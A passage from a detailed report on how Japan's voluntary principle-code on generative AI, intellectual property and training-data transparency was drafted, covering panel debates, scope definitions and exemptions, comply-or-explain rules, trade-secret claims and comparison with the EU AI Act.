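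JEITA gave its slides only to members because the slides described real business models. Its main example was a service that a company builds on another developer's model and adapts with its own data or data that customers have agreed to provide. JEITA wanted the code to begin with the areas where infringement was actually occurring.

### Members' questions on 23 April

The panel could not resolve a factual disagreement that arose in the second half of the meeting. Kusumoto, the recording industry's representative, had read out an opinion from IFPI, the industry's international federation, which cited foreign AI companies' practice as evidence that detailed disclosure was feasible. JEITA and ABEJA maintained that the Japanese draft was unusually demanding. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of that day, Atsushi Okada asked why these impressions differed so much and whether there were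 real examples. Kusumoto replied that some very large technology companies routinely disclosed this kind of information, but declined to name them. Kusumoto also mentioned their partnerships with the music business. The companies may therefore have been informing business partners under contract, which would be weak evidence of what they would publish.

Okada asked JEITA whether low-risk companies might use the code to their advantage, since a company that trains only on its own or licensed data could say so and attract customers. JEITA accepted that this was possible, but replied that companies could already publish such information under the AI Guidelines for Business. It added that complying with the new code would cost money even where the risk was low, and might require companies to change their internal procedures.

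Ueno and Tamura asked mainly how precisely a company could say whether it had used a particular website. ABEJA agreed that a company could technically say whether a site's top domain had been on a crawling list, but not which pages had ended up in the training data. JEITA would not accept Principles 2 and 3 at any level of detail. When Kiyoshi Shin asked about the burden on startups, Furukawa answered that it would fall first on their customers, such as a food shop with a chatbot on its website, who would then ask the startups for help.

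Yosuke Okada asked the groups on 21 April whether they found the draft stricter or looser than the EU AI Act, and repeated the question on 23 April. The industry groups called it stricter in several respects, while the publishers saw no need for the two to match. ABEJA, which Okada runs, was one of the companies that answered on the second day. The minutes record no comment on this. Okada ended by explaining that the panel had used the EU law as a benchmark in its earlier discussions, and that his question did not imply any attachment to it.

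### If only Japanese companies comply

Six of the nine groups raised the concern that foreign companies might not comply, which had already worried members in November. CODA, quoting a Japanese proverb, feared that "honest people would be made fools of". The Japan Association of New Economy, writing on behalf of companies that would have to make the disclosures, called the code a fatal handicap in international competition. Fukui told the panel that quite a few Japanese AI companies seemed to assume in their comments that they would comply. Fukui feared that if the large foreign companies did not, competition would be unfair, and decisions about AI risks and control over data would pass into foreign hands.

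The newspapers had spoken to AI companies and suggested two reasons for the poor compliance. Some companies had never heard of the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on AI and copyright. Others, mostly foreign, knew about it but were unsure whether Japanese law applied to them. Their uncertainty is reasonable, as Ueno had just observed, because the guidance interprets Japanese law and a company may have trained its model entirely abroad. The code has an advantage here because its questions about training can be put to any company serving Japan, wherever the training took place, although the code cannot compel an answer.

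Rights holders and industry both feared that foreign companies would not follow the code, but they proposed opposite responses. Rights holders wanted the government to put pressure on foreign companies. JIPA wanted the code to start with what those companies could accept and add more in stages. Yosuke Okada repeated a December warning against going further than the EU. Under JIPA's approach, foreign companies may accept the code because they would have to do almost nothing new, while the pressure that rights holders wanted could fail and leave Japanese companies alone to bear the burden.

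The groups proposed three kinds of remedy:

- **Outreach and monitoring.** The newspapers, CODA and the publishers asked the government to press foreign companies directly. CODA also wanted officials to monitor and evaluate compliance, and the recording industry wanted checks on companies in Japan and abroad.
- **Conditions on public money.** The newspapers suggested making compliance a requirement for government subsidies and similar support.
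- **Later legislation.** The newspapers wanted the government to consider a law quickly if companies did not improve. The recording industry also saw legal duties as an option if checks showed that the code was not working. CODA preferred to begin with a code because a law would take too long, and to legislate if problems arose in practice.

Outreach could help with companies that do not know the Japanese rules, but not with those that know them and decline to follow them. Subsidy conditions would mainly affect applicants for Japanese subsidies, which are probably more often domestic companies. Public procurement would reach more foreign suppliers. The BSA objected that the code has no clear basis in Japanese law, so favouring companies that follow it in procurement could conflict with Japan's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. Another commenter opposed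 incentives because small companies often could not afford to comply and would then lose out in government programmes. Member Fukuda still wanted incentives for companies that worked on transparency and safety, and asked that the rules treat foreign companies equally.

Fukui did not want to wait until other remedies had failed before considering a change to the law. Combining the code with a minimal legal amendment might make the code dramatically more effective, Fukui said, and the panel should keep discussing the idea. Fukui did not specify the amendment, but had proposed minimum legal duties in December. Fukui saw the recent appearance of Claude Mythos, an advanced model from Anthropic, as one sign that effective rules had become more urgent.

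Shin shared the fear that only domestic companies would bear the cost of complying, and was also very worried that the government might turn the code into binding law soon after it started. If the government passes a law because foreign companies refuse to comply, Japanese startups that followed the code from the beginning will haveborne that cost and will then have to meet the legal requirements too. Shin asked the newspapers and CODA whether the code could get foreign companies to comply. Neither claimed that it could without further government action. Nobody asked the BSA whether members such as OpenAI and Microsoft would accept the code, and the BSA did not say.

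### From April to August

The panel did not meet again until 18 August. In the meantime, officials revised the draft, largely through private exchanges. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the August meeting describe some of this work. The secretariat had asked about practical needs and used the answers to write new exemptions for AI systems built for particular industries. Atsushi Okada had discussed the unclear parts of the exemptions with officials before the meeting. Yosuke Okada thanked the officials for what must have been complicated negotiations.

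The government published its annual intellectual property plan for 2026 in June. Nobody mentioned it at the August meeting, where Counsellor Fukuda presented the changes as a response to the public consultation.

The comments led officials to delete the open-source exception, which let a company give licence details in place of some disclosures. Counsellor Fukuda explained that many comments from both businesses and rights holders had questioned it. JIPA thought the exception unfair to companies that used other models, and one commenter feared that a company could retrain an open model on its own data and still refuse to disclose anything. Businesses were divided, however, and the Japan Association of New Economy had called the exception extremely important in practice.

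The BSA did not get its second consultation, but it sent a further opinion on 20 August, two days after the panel approved the new draft. It welcomed the narrower coverage and the statement that the code was not legally binding, and was pleased that the government had adopted its proposals to some extent. The draft still contained Principles 2 and 3, which the BSA had asked the government to delete.

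## Which companies and services the code covers

Much of the redrafting between April and August dealt with which companies the code covers. Under a comply-or-explain method, the definitions can matter more than the wording of the principles, because a company outside the definitions does not have to follow the principles or explain why it doesn't. No official checks whether a company has read the definitions correctly.

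### The definitions in December and August

The December draft, in the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, identified developers and providers largely by the tasks they perform. The Cabinet Office's English version of the final text puts more weight on what they have offered to the public.

| Term | December draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
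| Generative AI | No definition | AI based on models that can generate text, images, programs or other content |
| Developer | Builds a generative AI system by developing a model, collecting and preparing data, training and testing, and has provided all or part of the system to the public | Builds a generative AI system and has "substantially provided" it to the public |
| Provider | Tests, integrates, supplies, supports or operates generative AI systems or services, and offers the public services that contain such systems | Has offered the public a service with a generative AI system built into an application, product, existing system or business process |
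| The public | Unspecified people, or a large number of specified people | The same |

The last definition is unclear in the English versions. The December version uses "a specified number of people" and the final one "specific groups", but the Japanese term in the August draft, 特定多数の者, means a large number of specified people. A members-only service with a hundred thousand subscribers therefore reaches the public, but a service sold to three named clients does not. The code sets no minimum for a "large" number.

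The secretariat also changed how the code uses its list of a developer's tasks. Under the December text, anyone who built a system by collecting data and training a model, and then released "all or part" of it, counted as a developer. The final text uses the same list to describe work that a contractor can do for a developer without being considered a developer itself.

The removal of "all or part" makes it less certain whether the code covers a laboratory that publishes a trained model for download without an application around it. Under the December draft, such a laboratory had clearly released part of a system, because the draft counted the model as one component. The final code no longer defines what a "system" consists of.

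The rule on foreign companies hardly changed. A business with no head office or main office in Japan falls under the code if it offers its system or service to Japan, which includes any system or service that Japanese nationals can use. Masayuki Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at Miyake & Partners, calls this extremely broad in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, a set of seminar slides on the August draft. The business needs neither a Japanese-language interface nor a Japanese subsidiary. Watanabe names Google and OpenAI as the sort of company the drafters had in mind. As worded, the rule also covers a small foreign developer that has never considered the Japanese market but whose website is open to everyone.

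Partway through, the final English translation of the code switches from "generative AI businesses" to "generative AI service businesses", including in the clause on foreign companies. The Japanese draft uses one term throughout. A foreign company that develops models but runs no service of its own could wrongly conclude from the English that the clause does not apply to it.

### JEITA's chain of business models

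The December draft had a single exclusion, for a system that uses data held by one company or individual and that only this company or individual uses. JEITA, the electronics industry association, argued on 23 April that this left far too much inside. The Cabinet Office's minutes record its example, a chain of business models that starts inside one company:

1. The company takes another developer's language model, trains it on its own data and gives the result to its staff.
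2. It makes a version for one particular customer, adding data that the customer has agreed to provide.
3. It sells to many customers, tailoring the product to each with that customer's information and sometimes adding public information as well.

JEITA regarded the in-house tool and the version for one customer as ordinary systems integration, which the draft did not cover. But once the company sold to many customers, the draft applied in full, even though the data still came mainly from the company's own files and consenting customers. JEITA wanted the government to assess risk by type of business and by field. It said the EU AI Act narrows its scope according to risk, while the Japanese draft treated almost all generative AI alike.

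The argument is good for the added data. But JEITA's own example allows for public information at the end of the chain, and once the company uses that, it can no longer say that everyone whose material it uses has agreed. The chain also begins with somebody else's language model. If that model learned from novels or news articles, a customer may get recognisable passages from them, however carefully the company chose the data it added.

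JEITA's other example was "physical AI", meaning AI for machines and robots. Such systems are trained largely on companies' know-how, which does not circulate widely as films or novels do. According to JEITA, it is usually clear who holds the rights to this data, and developers routinely obtain permission to use it. Little infringement is likely, while disclosing the data's sources could help competitors. Companies could refuse to disclose sources by citing trade secrecy, but JEITA noted that others at the hearings had objected to blanket refusals on that ground. It preferred that the code not apply to such systems.

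This is a stronger case than the chain of business models because it depends on the kind of data used for training. A robot arm that learns from recordings of one factory's assembly line doesn't threaten novelists. The case would be weaker for a robot model trained partly on web videos, so "physical AI" isn't a safe category just because it produces movement.

A service closed to outsiders may also harm rights holders. The newspapers had complained that some AI companies get articles from another business. An assistant that answers employees' questions from a store of such articles may replace subscriptions without anyone at the newspaper seeing its answers. The commercial broadcasters asked AI companies to exclude sites whose owners object from both training and RAG, and did not distinguish between open and closed services. Limiting who can use a system reduces the number of people who see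 infringing output, but it does not show how the operator obtained the material, which is what the code is about.

### Contractors and researchers

Under the secretariat's new exclusion for contractors, a company that takes on only part of the development work for a developer, such as collecting data or training a model, is in principle not itself a developer. Similarly, a company that handles only part of the testing, integration, supply or user support for a generative AI business is in principle not a provider. The exclusion does not apply to a contractor that is, in substance, the one offering the system or service to the public. The English version calls these contractors "individuals", but the Japanese word, 者, also covers companies.

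Watanabe advises IT contractors to settle in the contract whether they are delivering finished work or running a service under their own name. That is sensible, though the test of whose name is on the service comes from Watanabe, not the code. The drafters also left a gap between doing part of the work and offering the result to the public. If a contractor builds an entire system and the client then opens it to the public, the contractor has done more than "part" of the work, so the exclusion does not fit, but the contractor may never have dealt with the public. Whether the code covers the contractor then depends on how "substantially" is read.

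The exclusion for research adds little. It applies to people who carry out research and development without offering anything to the public, and the December draft's definition of a developer already left them out because it required provision to the public. The exclusion does not exempt a non-profit laboratory that opens its system to everyone, because the definition of a developer applies "regardless of purpose".

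### A client's own data: companies A to C

The secretariat widened the December exclusion for systems built on one company's data. The data provider may now share the system with a "limited circle" of its choosing. Corporate groups and organisations can also pool their members' data if the members supplying it have agreed to its use.

The code illustrates this with three companies. Company A offers a general-purpose AI system to the public. Company B, under licence from A, uses company C's data to build a version for C's internal work and supplies it to C. Company C then offers that system, for instance as a chatbot, only to its own customers. The code does not cover B or C, as long as the system generates content based only on data that C provided. It still covers A, because A serves the public.

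The English and Japanese texts differ on whose data qualifies. The final English version refers to developers using "their own data", which would not even describe B in the example, since B works with C's data. The August draft refers to data that one company or individual "holds" (保有する). Companies hold many works by other people, such as press cuttings, manuals and stock photographs. The Japanese wording of the example is narrower, referring to data that C holds about C, but the English omits "about C". Read literally, the general rule in Japanese could cover an in-house assistant filled with newspaper articles. The required permission would not prevent this, because it comes from the group members who supplied the data, not from the copyright owners.

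The condition on B is also hard to apply. Watanabe urges caution even with ordinary RAG, because the underlying model helps to compose the answer. In the example, B's product is adapted from A's, so every sentence it produces depends partly on what A's model learned before C supplied anything. On a strict reading, neither B's product nor any other like it could meet the condition. The drafters presumably meant that the substance of the answers must come from C's documents, but they did not say what happens when the model fills a gap from its general training.

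In April, JEITA had also raised the problem of a supplier that sells one RAG service to many customers and connects each copy only to that customer's documents. It was unclear whether each copy would count as using one company's data. JEITA thought that the code's purpose pointed towards exempting such a service, but that companies would find it hard to decide case by case. The final examples do not settle this. The supplier is in B's position many times over if each copy is considered separately, but it looks much more like company E, which the code covers, if the service is treated as one product with many buyers.

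### Products for one industry: companies D to L

Company E licenses a general-purpose system from company D, adapts it to industry X and supplies it to companies F, G and H in that industry. E is a generative AI business under the code, even though it sells only to businesses in one industry. However, it is responsible only for what it has added to D's system. The code assumes that D will follow the principles for the rest.

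This makes compliance much easier for E. Watanabe suggests that a company in its position refer readers to the original developer's disclosures and then describe its own additions, such as extra training data, the documents used for RAG and any filters. But D can decline to follow the code. If it does, E can fully describe its own small additions while the underlying training data, which is likely to be what rights holders most want to know about, stays undisclosed. The drafters also stated this limit only for E's situation and did not say whether a company that builds a general consumer app on D's system is responsible only for its own additions, although the same reasoning would apply.

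They also did not classify F, G and H. As long as these companies use the product internally, they offer nothing to the public. If F puts the product on its website for customers, F cannot simply claim company C's exemption, because E did not build the product on F's data alone.

Some industry-specific products are exempt, namely those with an extremely low risk of generating content that infringes other people's rights. The examples cover three situations:

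- The system generates, with "extremely high frequency", content in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work.
- With the same frequency, it generates nothing more than statistics, inference results or similar material for making decisions.
- A developer uses only data from companies I, J, K and L in industry X, supplies the product to those four companies, and has built it to generate content only from their data.

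The exemption for statistics is partly redundant. Watanabe gives credit scoring, anomaly detection and demand forecasting as likely candidates, but a system that outputs only a score may not be "generative AI" under the new definition. The exemption is more useful for a forecasting tool that is built on a language model and could generate text, but almost always returns a number.

E and the developer serving companies I to L both sell to several companies in one industry, but only the latter is restricted to data its customers supplied. A supplier that adds material from elsewhere loses the exemption, which makes pooling data within an industry attractive.

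### The questions of 18 August

When the panel saw these passages at its August meeting, Atsushi Okada welcomed the wider exemptions but found their logic hard to follow. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he first asked whether "limited circle" was an interpretation of "the public" or a separate policy exception. If it interprets "the public", it should mean a small number of specified people, but the example exempts company C however many customers it has.

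The answer matters to businesses like the food shop with a website chatbot that ABEJA mentioned in April. Suppose the shop has 50,000 registered customers. If "limited circle" means a small number of people, the shop serves the public and the code covers it. If the phrase creates a separate exception, the shop may be exempt as long as it restricts the chatbot to those customers. If any visitor to the site can use the chatbot, neither reading clearly exempts the shop, because the visitors are unspecified people and hardly a limited circle.

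The secretariat replied to Okada's other points but never directly answered this one. Tatsuhiro Ueno, discussing the same passage, thought the limited circle was in effect much the same as "specified" people, and the officials neither confirmed nor corrected this. The wording is ambiguous. The passage begins "for clarity", which suggests that it explains the existing definition, but the example of company C makes sense for a large customer base only if the passage creates an exception. The example is the better guide because companies will compare themselves with it.

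Okada then asked why the exemption for low-risk systems appears under the heading on industry-specific products. It could be read as limited to those products, or as a general rule that happened to be placed there. The secretariat answered that it had organised the examples around the needs companies had described, and that dropping the limit might narrow the code's protection more than necessary.

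Ueno pressed officials on why a service that almost never produces infringing content should have to serve a single industry to be exempt. They explained that an industry-specific service can still be a service to the public, and that the low-risk ones are exempt despite this. Ueno then asked whether a broader service with equally good safeguards would remain covered. Officials first answered "no", but then said that the industry condition applies to the whole passage, which means that the broader service does remain covered. They also repeated that serving one industry does not take a company outside "the public", which Ueno had not disputed.

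Toshiko Takenaka told the meeting she had mainly worried that low-risk data of the kind used in physical AI would be included, and she praised the new text for resolving this. Yoshiyuki Tamura then pointed out that a robot system whose output contains nobody's creative expression does not become riskier because it is useful in several industries. The secretariat said that companies currently develop physical AI industry by industry, and that the text reflected this. Tamura replied that more general systems would be a desirable direction for innovation, and that the code might as well allow for them now by moving the example about creative expression out of the passage about industries.

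The officials gave their main reason only at this point. They said they had defined the low-risk category quite broadly and feared that some companies would exploit it to gain an advantage over others, contrary to the purpose of the code. They said the industry condition was meant to prevent this, and that they would keep general-purpose systems in mind for later revisions. Tamura said he had not really changed his view, but he did not insist.

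The fear is reasonable, given how the examples are worded. Most of what an ordinary chatbot writes is e-mails, summaries and computer code in which no reader would recognise an existing work. Its operator could argue that it produces harmless content with "extremely high frequency", even if it also draws Doraemon when given the right prompt. Without the industry condition, the largest general-purpose services might use this argument to avoid the code entirely, and they would not have to publish a reason.

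The condition is a poor measure of risk, though, since it keeps a harmless general-purpose robot system inside the code because many industries might use it. A stricter test of the output, such as checking how a system behaves when users try to obtain protected characters, would have addressed Ueno's and Tamura's objections more directly, but nobody at the meeting proposed one.

The final text keeps the exemption under the industry heading and still does not explain "limited circle". The misreading that Okada foresaw had already happened by then. Watanabe's slides include a flowchart for companies unsure whether the code covers them, with a step for whether the risk of infringing output is extremely low but none for whether the product serves one industry. A company whose general-purpose system carries that low risk would conclude from the flowchart that it is exempt, which is the opposite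 of what the secretariat told Ueno.

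## Whether a voluntary code would bind in practice

A company that falls within these definitions still has to decide whether to accept the code. Under the Cabinet Office's English version, acceptance has four steps:

1. The company declares on its corporate website that it accepts the principles.
2. It describes there what it does under each principle and gives its reasons for any it does not follow.
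3. It reports this to the secretariat on a prescribed form.
4. It reviews the entry each year "as a general rule" and announces any update.

The secretariat then adds the company to a public list, with a link to its page, without checking what the page contains. Under the code, companies are also to receive a reference form to work from. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 18 August, Counsellor Fukuda told the panel that the sample disclosures would serve as that form.

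The December draft asked for a review every year without exception. Fukuda explained that officials had relaxed this partly because the code has no legal force. Officials did not adopt two other industry requests. At the April hearings, JIPA asked for entries covering a single business or AI system instead of a whole company. The Japan Association of New Economy wanted to let listed companies put the information in the governance and securities reports they already publish.

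Companies that do not accept the code do not have to explain why. The draft expected reasons only from companies that accepted the code but left out a principle, although the BSA's January comment said it would require explanations from companies that stayed out. A company that stays out is missing from the list, and a reader cannot tell whether it refused, has never heard of the code or thinks the definitions exclude it.

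### The argument that the code is compulsory in practice

The BSA argued that three features of the December draft, as it read them, together made a supposedly voluntary scheme a de facto obligation. The government would publish the names of companies that accepted the code, expect an explanation from those that did not, and then assess companies' conduct and reward it in government projects. The BSA told the panel on 21 April that companies that did not comply would be at a severe disadvantage, and that the draft had caused a stir among AI companies.

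JEITA reached a similar conclusion by considering only the incentives. JIPA, more mildly, asked officials to keep the scheme from becoming compulsory in practice, since companies might feel pressured to comply when they would rather explain. One commenter feared that even an honest explanation could start damaging rumours about a company.

Some supporters of the code wanted it to be compulsory. According to the minutes of 21 April, officials read out one commenter's proposal to bar a company from offering its AI service until its explanation had been accepted as adequate. The same commenter wanted the yearly review to push companies to comply, so that they could not give the same excuse indefinitely. The secretariat adopted neither idea.

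Pressure could also come from customers. Another commenter hoped that businesses buying AI would use the disclosures to vet their suppliers. Watanabe's seminar slides for company lawyers describe the code as something they cannot ignore, even though it carries no penalties, because the list lets business partners see who has responded. The Stewardship Code works the same way. A customer's request would not create a legal duty, but a startup that depends on two or three large Japanese clients may have little choice if they ask it to file. A global company with millions of users can more easily decline.

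### The missing sentence on incentives

The government's incentives were the best evidence for the industry argument, because the state would have attached consequences to a company's choice. They also fitted badly with the rest of the December draft, under which the secretariat would not review filings. The government was expected to evaluate companies' disclosures and conduct before granting incentives, so someone else in government would have had to make that assessment.

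The August draft drops the sentence. It notes the deletion of the open-source exception but not this change, and Fukuda did not mention the change when explaining the amendments to the panel, so the minutes contain no reason for it. The most likely reason is the industry's opposition, especially the BSA's warning about international procurement rules.

Yosuke Okada still had concerns at the August meeting, where he asked officials to make sure that the code did not become an excessive burden in government tenders or in reviews of companies seeking a stock-exchange listing. They did not respond to this point. The deletion removes an official hint of rewards but does not rule them out, because nothing in the final code prevents a ministry from mentioning it in a tender. The newspapers, which wanted subsidies to depend on compliance, can still ask for that, but they can no longer cite the code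 in support.

Officials also added a statement that the code is not a legally binding norm, as the BSA had requested. However, they broadened the provision for later changes. The December draft provided only for its own revision, while the final text provides for "appropriate measures", including revision, and lists the code's effectiveness in operation among the things to consider. Such measures could include new legislation, which brings the text closer to the position of Taro Nakahara, the civil lawyer on the panel, who had wanted to keep legislation possible.

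### Trade secrets as a way out

Rights holders had the opposite worry, that the code would bind nobody. The December draft did not force companies to disclose trade secrets, and it let each company decide what counted as one. Kusumoto of the recording industry told the panel on 23 April that this could leave the code hollow, since a company could withhold almost anything by calling it secret. According to the minutes, Kusumoto also feared that outsiders could not see how companies made that decision. The recording industry asked the drafters to consider rights holders' needs, as well as commercial importance, when deciding how much detail to request.

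The newspapers' association thought the same provision should reassure companies. It did not consider the requested disclosures excessive, and pointed out that a company facing real harm could avoid them by explaining why. The association assumed that companies would use the provision only when they had something to protect.

Companies also wanted a clearer rule. JIPA said that everybody would accept some claims of secrecy, such as one based on a confidential contract with another company, but businesses needed examples to judge the harder cases. The BSA saw a tension between the draft's promise not to force companies to reveal trade secrets and its expectation that disclosures would become standardised as more companies filed them. The BSA had a point, because a company that withholds what all its competitors publish will attract attention even if the code allows it to.

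The secretariat strengthened the protection in August by repeating the promise under each of the three principles and extending it to information about safety and security. The BSA had explained in January that if attackers learn how a company has tuned a model to detect malicious software, they can change their software to avoid detection. Even a yes-or-no answer about a web address can help them, because security companies train web filters on large numbers of addresses, and confirming that one is in the data could warn its owner that the filter recognises it. The BSA had proposed special treatment for cybersecurity systems, but the new wording protects the security information of any company the code covers.

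The change also limited which information is protected. In the English version of the December draft, the protected information was "including, but not limited to, trade secrets". The August draft in Japanese defines it as trade secrets and information about safety or security (をいう, "means"), which leaves out other information that a company would merely prefer to keep private. The final English version uses "including" again, so a foreign company could think the protection is wider than the Japanese wording suggests.

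Under Principles 2 and 3, a company that believes the answer to a request is a trade secret should first consider the request sincerely and discuss it, an expectation already in the December draft. Rights holders are not assured of an answer, even after that discussion.

### Tamura's proposal and the plea for restraint

At the end of the first hearing, Yoshiyuki Tamura suggested a way to meet both sides' concerns. The government would publish which companies followed the code, and a company that withheld something would count as following it only if it gave a reasonable ground. Tamura admitted that reasonableness might be hard to judge, but thought that a guideline needed some incentive to comply.

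The proposal would have made the list more informative. A company with a real secret could have kept it without looking evasive, and one that wrote "trade secret" beside every item would have gained nothing. But somebody would have had to judge whether each claim of secrecy was justified, often without seeing the information. Officials would also have had to decide which companies deserved public approval, which would have strengthened the BSA's claim that the scheme was compulsory.

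The secretariat kept its rule against reviewing filings, although the commercial broadcasters had called the lack of review a weakness while still wanting the code to start. A company that describes its data in detail can therefore appear on the same list as one that gives a stock excuse for every item. Readers have to follow the links and judge for themselves.

In August, officials also added a request under Principle 1 that everyone, including those readers, refrain from immediately criticising a company solely because it has not disclosed some of the listed items. They may have been responding to the comment about damaging rumours. The request fits poorly with the rest of the code, which relies on public opinion and the market because it has no other sanction. But it covers only criticism of the omission itself, so a newspaper can still criticise a company for giving an empty reason or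 making a false statement.

### What counts as an explanation

The general standard is loose. A company may leave out a principle it considers inappropriate in its circumstances if it fully explains the omission and tries to make users and rights holders understand. In January, the Japan Association of New Economy complained that it was unclear what counted as an acceptable reason, and asked for collections of good examples. Another commenter wanted the government to recognise "technical constraints" and "excessive burden" as valid reasons.

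The final code and the officials' answers in August deal with five kinds of reason.

| Reason a company gives | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Disclosure is technically impossible | Counts as an explanation under Principles 2 and 3, if the company gives the necessary grounds |
| Disclosure would reveal trade secrets or security information | A separate ground, under the code's general provisions |
| The company has no system for handling requests yet | Not enough; the company must say when it expects to have one, considering its size |
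| A contract or the terms of use restrict the principle | Not enough; the company must say why it has that restriction |
| Compliance would cost too much | Hard to accept on its own, according to the secretariat |

The rule on missing systems was already in the December draft. It sets no deadline and lets a small company name a later date than a large one. In the English version, the passage under Principle 3 mistakenly refers to a system for Principle 2, where the August draft in Japanese refers to "this principle".

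The rule on contract terms applies even to a company that says it follows every principle. If the company accepts Principle 3 but its terms of use allow answers only to corporate customers, it would have to give its other users a further explanation and could not simply quote the clause.

The drafters added the rule on technical impossibility in August. At the meeting, Kiyoshi Shin asked how far a small company could cite a lack of money under the rule. Officials replied that the rule covered only technical impossibility and that they would find it hard to accept cost alone as a reason. They said businesses already have to meet various social norms and should cover the expense through their business models. They left open a narrow exception for technology so expensive that only a few companies could obtain it, since using it might be close to impossible for everyone else.

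Under Principles 2 and 3, a company may consider cost when it sets its policy for handling requests, and it may charge a fee or limit how many requests it accepts. But cost should not be its only reason for refusing to answer at all.

Yosuke Okada then asked whether "technically" impossible included cases where disclosure would destroy a company's technical lead over competitors. Officials said this was closer to a trade secret. Okada asked whether a company could use trade secrets as the "necessary grounds" for claiming technical impossibility. Officials said no, and that the company should instead state that it was withholding the information because the code does not require disclosure of trade secrets. Okada thought the interpretation was open to debate, but was satisfied that either reason would count as an explanation.

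Under the code, secrecy is easier to claim than technical impossibility. A company that claims technical impossibility has to support the claim, although the BSA complained in its opinion of 20 August that the "necessary grounds" were unclear. The code does not require evidence that something is secret. A company that kept poor records and also has something to hide will probably cite secrecy.

The secretariat's sample disclosures do little to discourage this. Koji Okumura observed that they contained only one example of an explanation, in which a company does not name the business that licensed a model to it. The company cites a contractual duty of confidentiality and says the matter concerns the core of its own business. Under the drafters' own rule, a contract term that restricts disclosure is not enough by itself, so the explanation depends largely on the second reason, which almost any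 company could copy. Okumura asked for more examples, including some for Principles 2 and 3. Officials said they could not easily add them right away but would work on it, possibly through a list of frequently asked questions.

These answers also have limited force because the secretariat does not review filings. A company that gives cost as its only reason can still submit the form and join the list. The officials' reply to Shin mainly gives critics a standard for judging such a company.

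### Why the open-source exception went

The December draft had let companies that build on open-source software, which anyone may use and change under a published licence, give details of the licence, an easier option than an explanation. Such companies may not know what data the original developers used.

A software licence was a poor substitute for disclosing training data, because it sets out what people may do with the software and usually doesn't identify the novels or photographs used in training. The exception also covered companies that used open-source software for only part of their business. Such software is common in AI development, so many companies could have tried to claim the exception.

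Officials deleted the exception because both businesses and rights holders had questioned it. IFPI, the international recording federation, compared it with the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models, which IFPI said does not cover the records and disclosure of training data that rights holders want. Another commenter complained instead that the Japanese exception was too narrow to reduce the burden much.

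A company that builds on an open model without knowing its original training data can still name the model, state that the original developer has not published the data, and describe the data it added itself. This is more useful than a licence because an illustrator then knows whom to ask next. Under Principles 2 and 3, a service provider that cannot answer a question about its training data should name the model's developer.

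### How the code differs from the EU rules

Reactions to the December draft's reference to the EU AI Act were mixed. One commenter in the secretariat's digest welcomed the attention to EU alignment because it would keep Japan from being at a disadvantage. Furukawa, the ABEJA lawyer who spoke for the eleven startups, told the panel that this was a misunderstanding.

Furukawa explained that the EU originally planned to regulate AI by its use. Some uses would be banned, others would count as high-risk, and the rest would face lighter rules. This did not work for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody can tell in advance how people will use them. The EU therefore added separate duties for developers of these models, who must give companies building on them the information those companies need to meet the rules for their own uses. Furukawa compared the Japanese draft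 with these duties item by item.

| Request in the December draft | EU counterpart, according to Furukawa |
|---|---|
| Publish information about the model, such as its architecture and training method | Similar information, but for the government and companies that build on the model, under confidentiality agreements |
| Publish information about training data | Essentially the same |
| Publish information about accountability | None |
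| Publish what the company does to protect intellectual property | The code of practice asks for similar measures, but not for their publication |
| Answer requests under Principles 2 and 3 | None |

The difference in audience creates extra work. A developer can give a business customer a confidential technical document, but it cannot put the same document on its website. Furukawa said the developer would have to write a separate version for Japan, even if it already followed the EU rules.

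The Japanese and EU codes also cover different companies. The BSA noted that the EU's code of practice of July 2025 is limited to developers of foundation models and companies whose models pose systemic risks. JIPA added that the EU considers a model's scale, measured by the amount of computation. The Japanese code covers startups too, and its exemptions depend on customers, data and the risk of infringing output, not on the model's size.

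Article 53 of the EU act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, so industry groups exaggerated when they described EU disclosure as only for authorities and business customers. The Japanese request for a public outline of training data, the subject that matters most to rights holders, is therefore not unusual. The code goes beyond the EU act by also asking for public information about models and accountability, and by including a right to ask about particular web addresses.

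The newspapers' association thought that the EU act and the Japanese code could not be ranked simply, because the act is a law with penalties and the code is not. The book publishers said that copyright law differs between countries, so identical disclosure rules would be odd. The recording industry was willing to start with the code but hoped Japan would eventually adopt legal duties like those in the EU. The Japanese draft was stricter in several places about how much information companies should disclose, but far more lenient towards companies that refused. These differences help to explain why the two sides did not address each other's points.

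### The Hiroshima alternative

Furukawa also disputed that the EU represented the international mainstream, and named South Korea as about the only other country with a similar AI law. Furukawa therefore preferred the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The BSA likewise argued that the draft departed from the risk-based approach Japan had promoted through that process.

This would be a sensible way to reduce duplicate work under Principle 1, since a company could prepare one report for several countries. Foreign developers might also be more willing to complete a form they already knew. But neither Furukawa nor the BSA explained how the framework would help an illustrator find out whether a company had collected pictures from a particular website. That was not a defect for them, because they opposed Principle 2 anyway, but it would have removed one of the main reasons rights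 holders had for wanting the code.

The secretariat dropped the reference to the EU act but did not replace it with one to the Hiroshima framework. Fukuda said the reference had prompted comments comparing the two texts, and that officials had removed it to avoid misunderstandings, since the code was only soft law. Principle 1 now applies "for the time being", and officials added a passage to it expressing the hope that the parties will develop internationally consistent ways to make training data transparent. This leaves room for a shared reporting system later, without naming one.

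The requests that resembled European rules remained after the reference was removed. Yosuke Okada pointed out in August that the debate about robots.txt had come from the EU act, and that digital watermarks were not yet an established technology. Principle 1 still included both, and Okada warned that they could cause concern later.

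## What companies are asked to publish about their models and training data

Companies do not have to include the training data itself in the outline they publish under Principle 1, although Jiji Press described the panel's plan as urging firms "to disclose their AI training data". A company that cannot disclose one item may give its reasons for that item and still comply with the rest. In August, officials added a sentence saying so.

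The code refers companies to a separate set of sample disclosures for the level of detail, which the government published on the same day as the code, according to the National Diet Library. The samples look like a completed form with circles and triangles in place of names and dates. The English set, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, is partly out of date. Its opening note still describes the samples as help for people commenting in the public consultation, and its description of training data omits RAG. The Japanese samples that the Cabinet Office gave the panel in August have neither problem.

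The first half of Principle 1 covers models, data and decisions.

| Item | What the company outlines | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and history | Version, release date, revisions | A version number and two dates |
| Architecture and design | Type of design, licences from other companies, hardware and software needed | "Transformer architecture", a contract with a named company, the memory required |
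| Terms of use | Intended, restricted and prohibited uses | No unlawful use, with a link to the terms |
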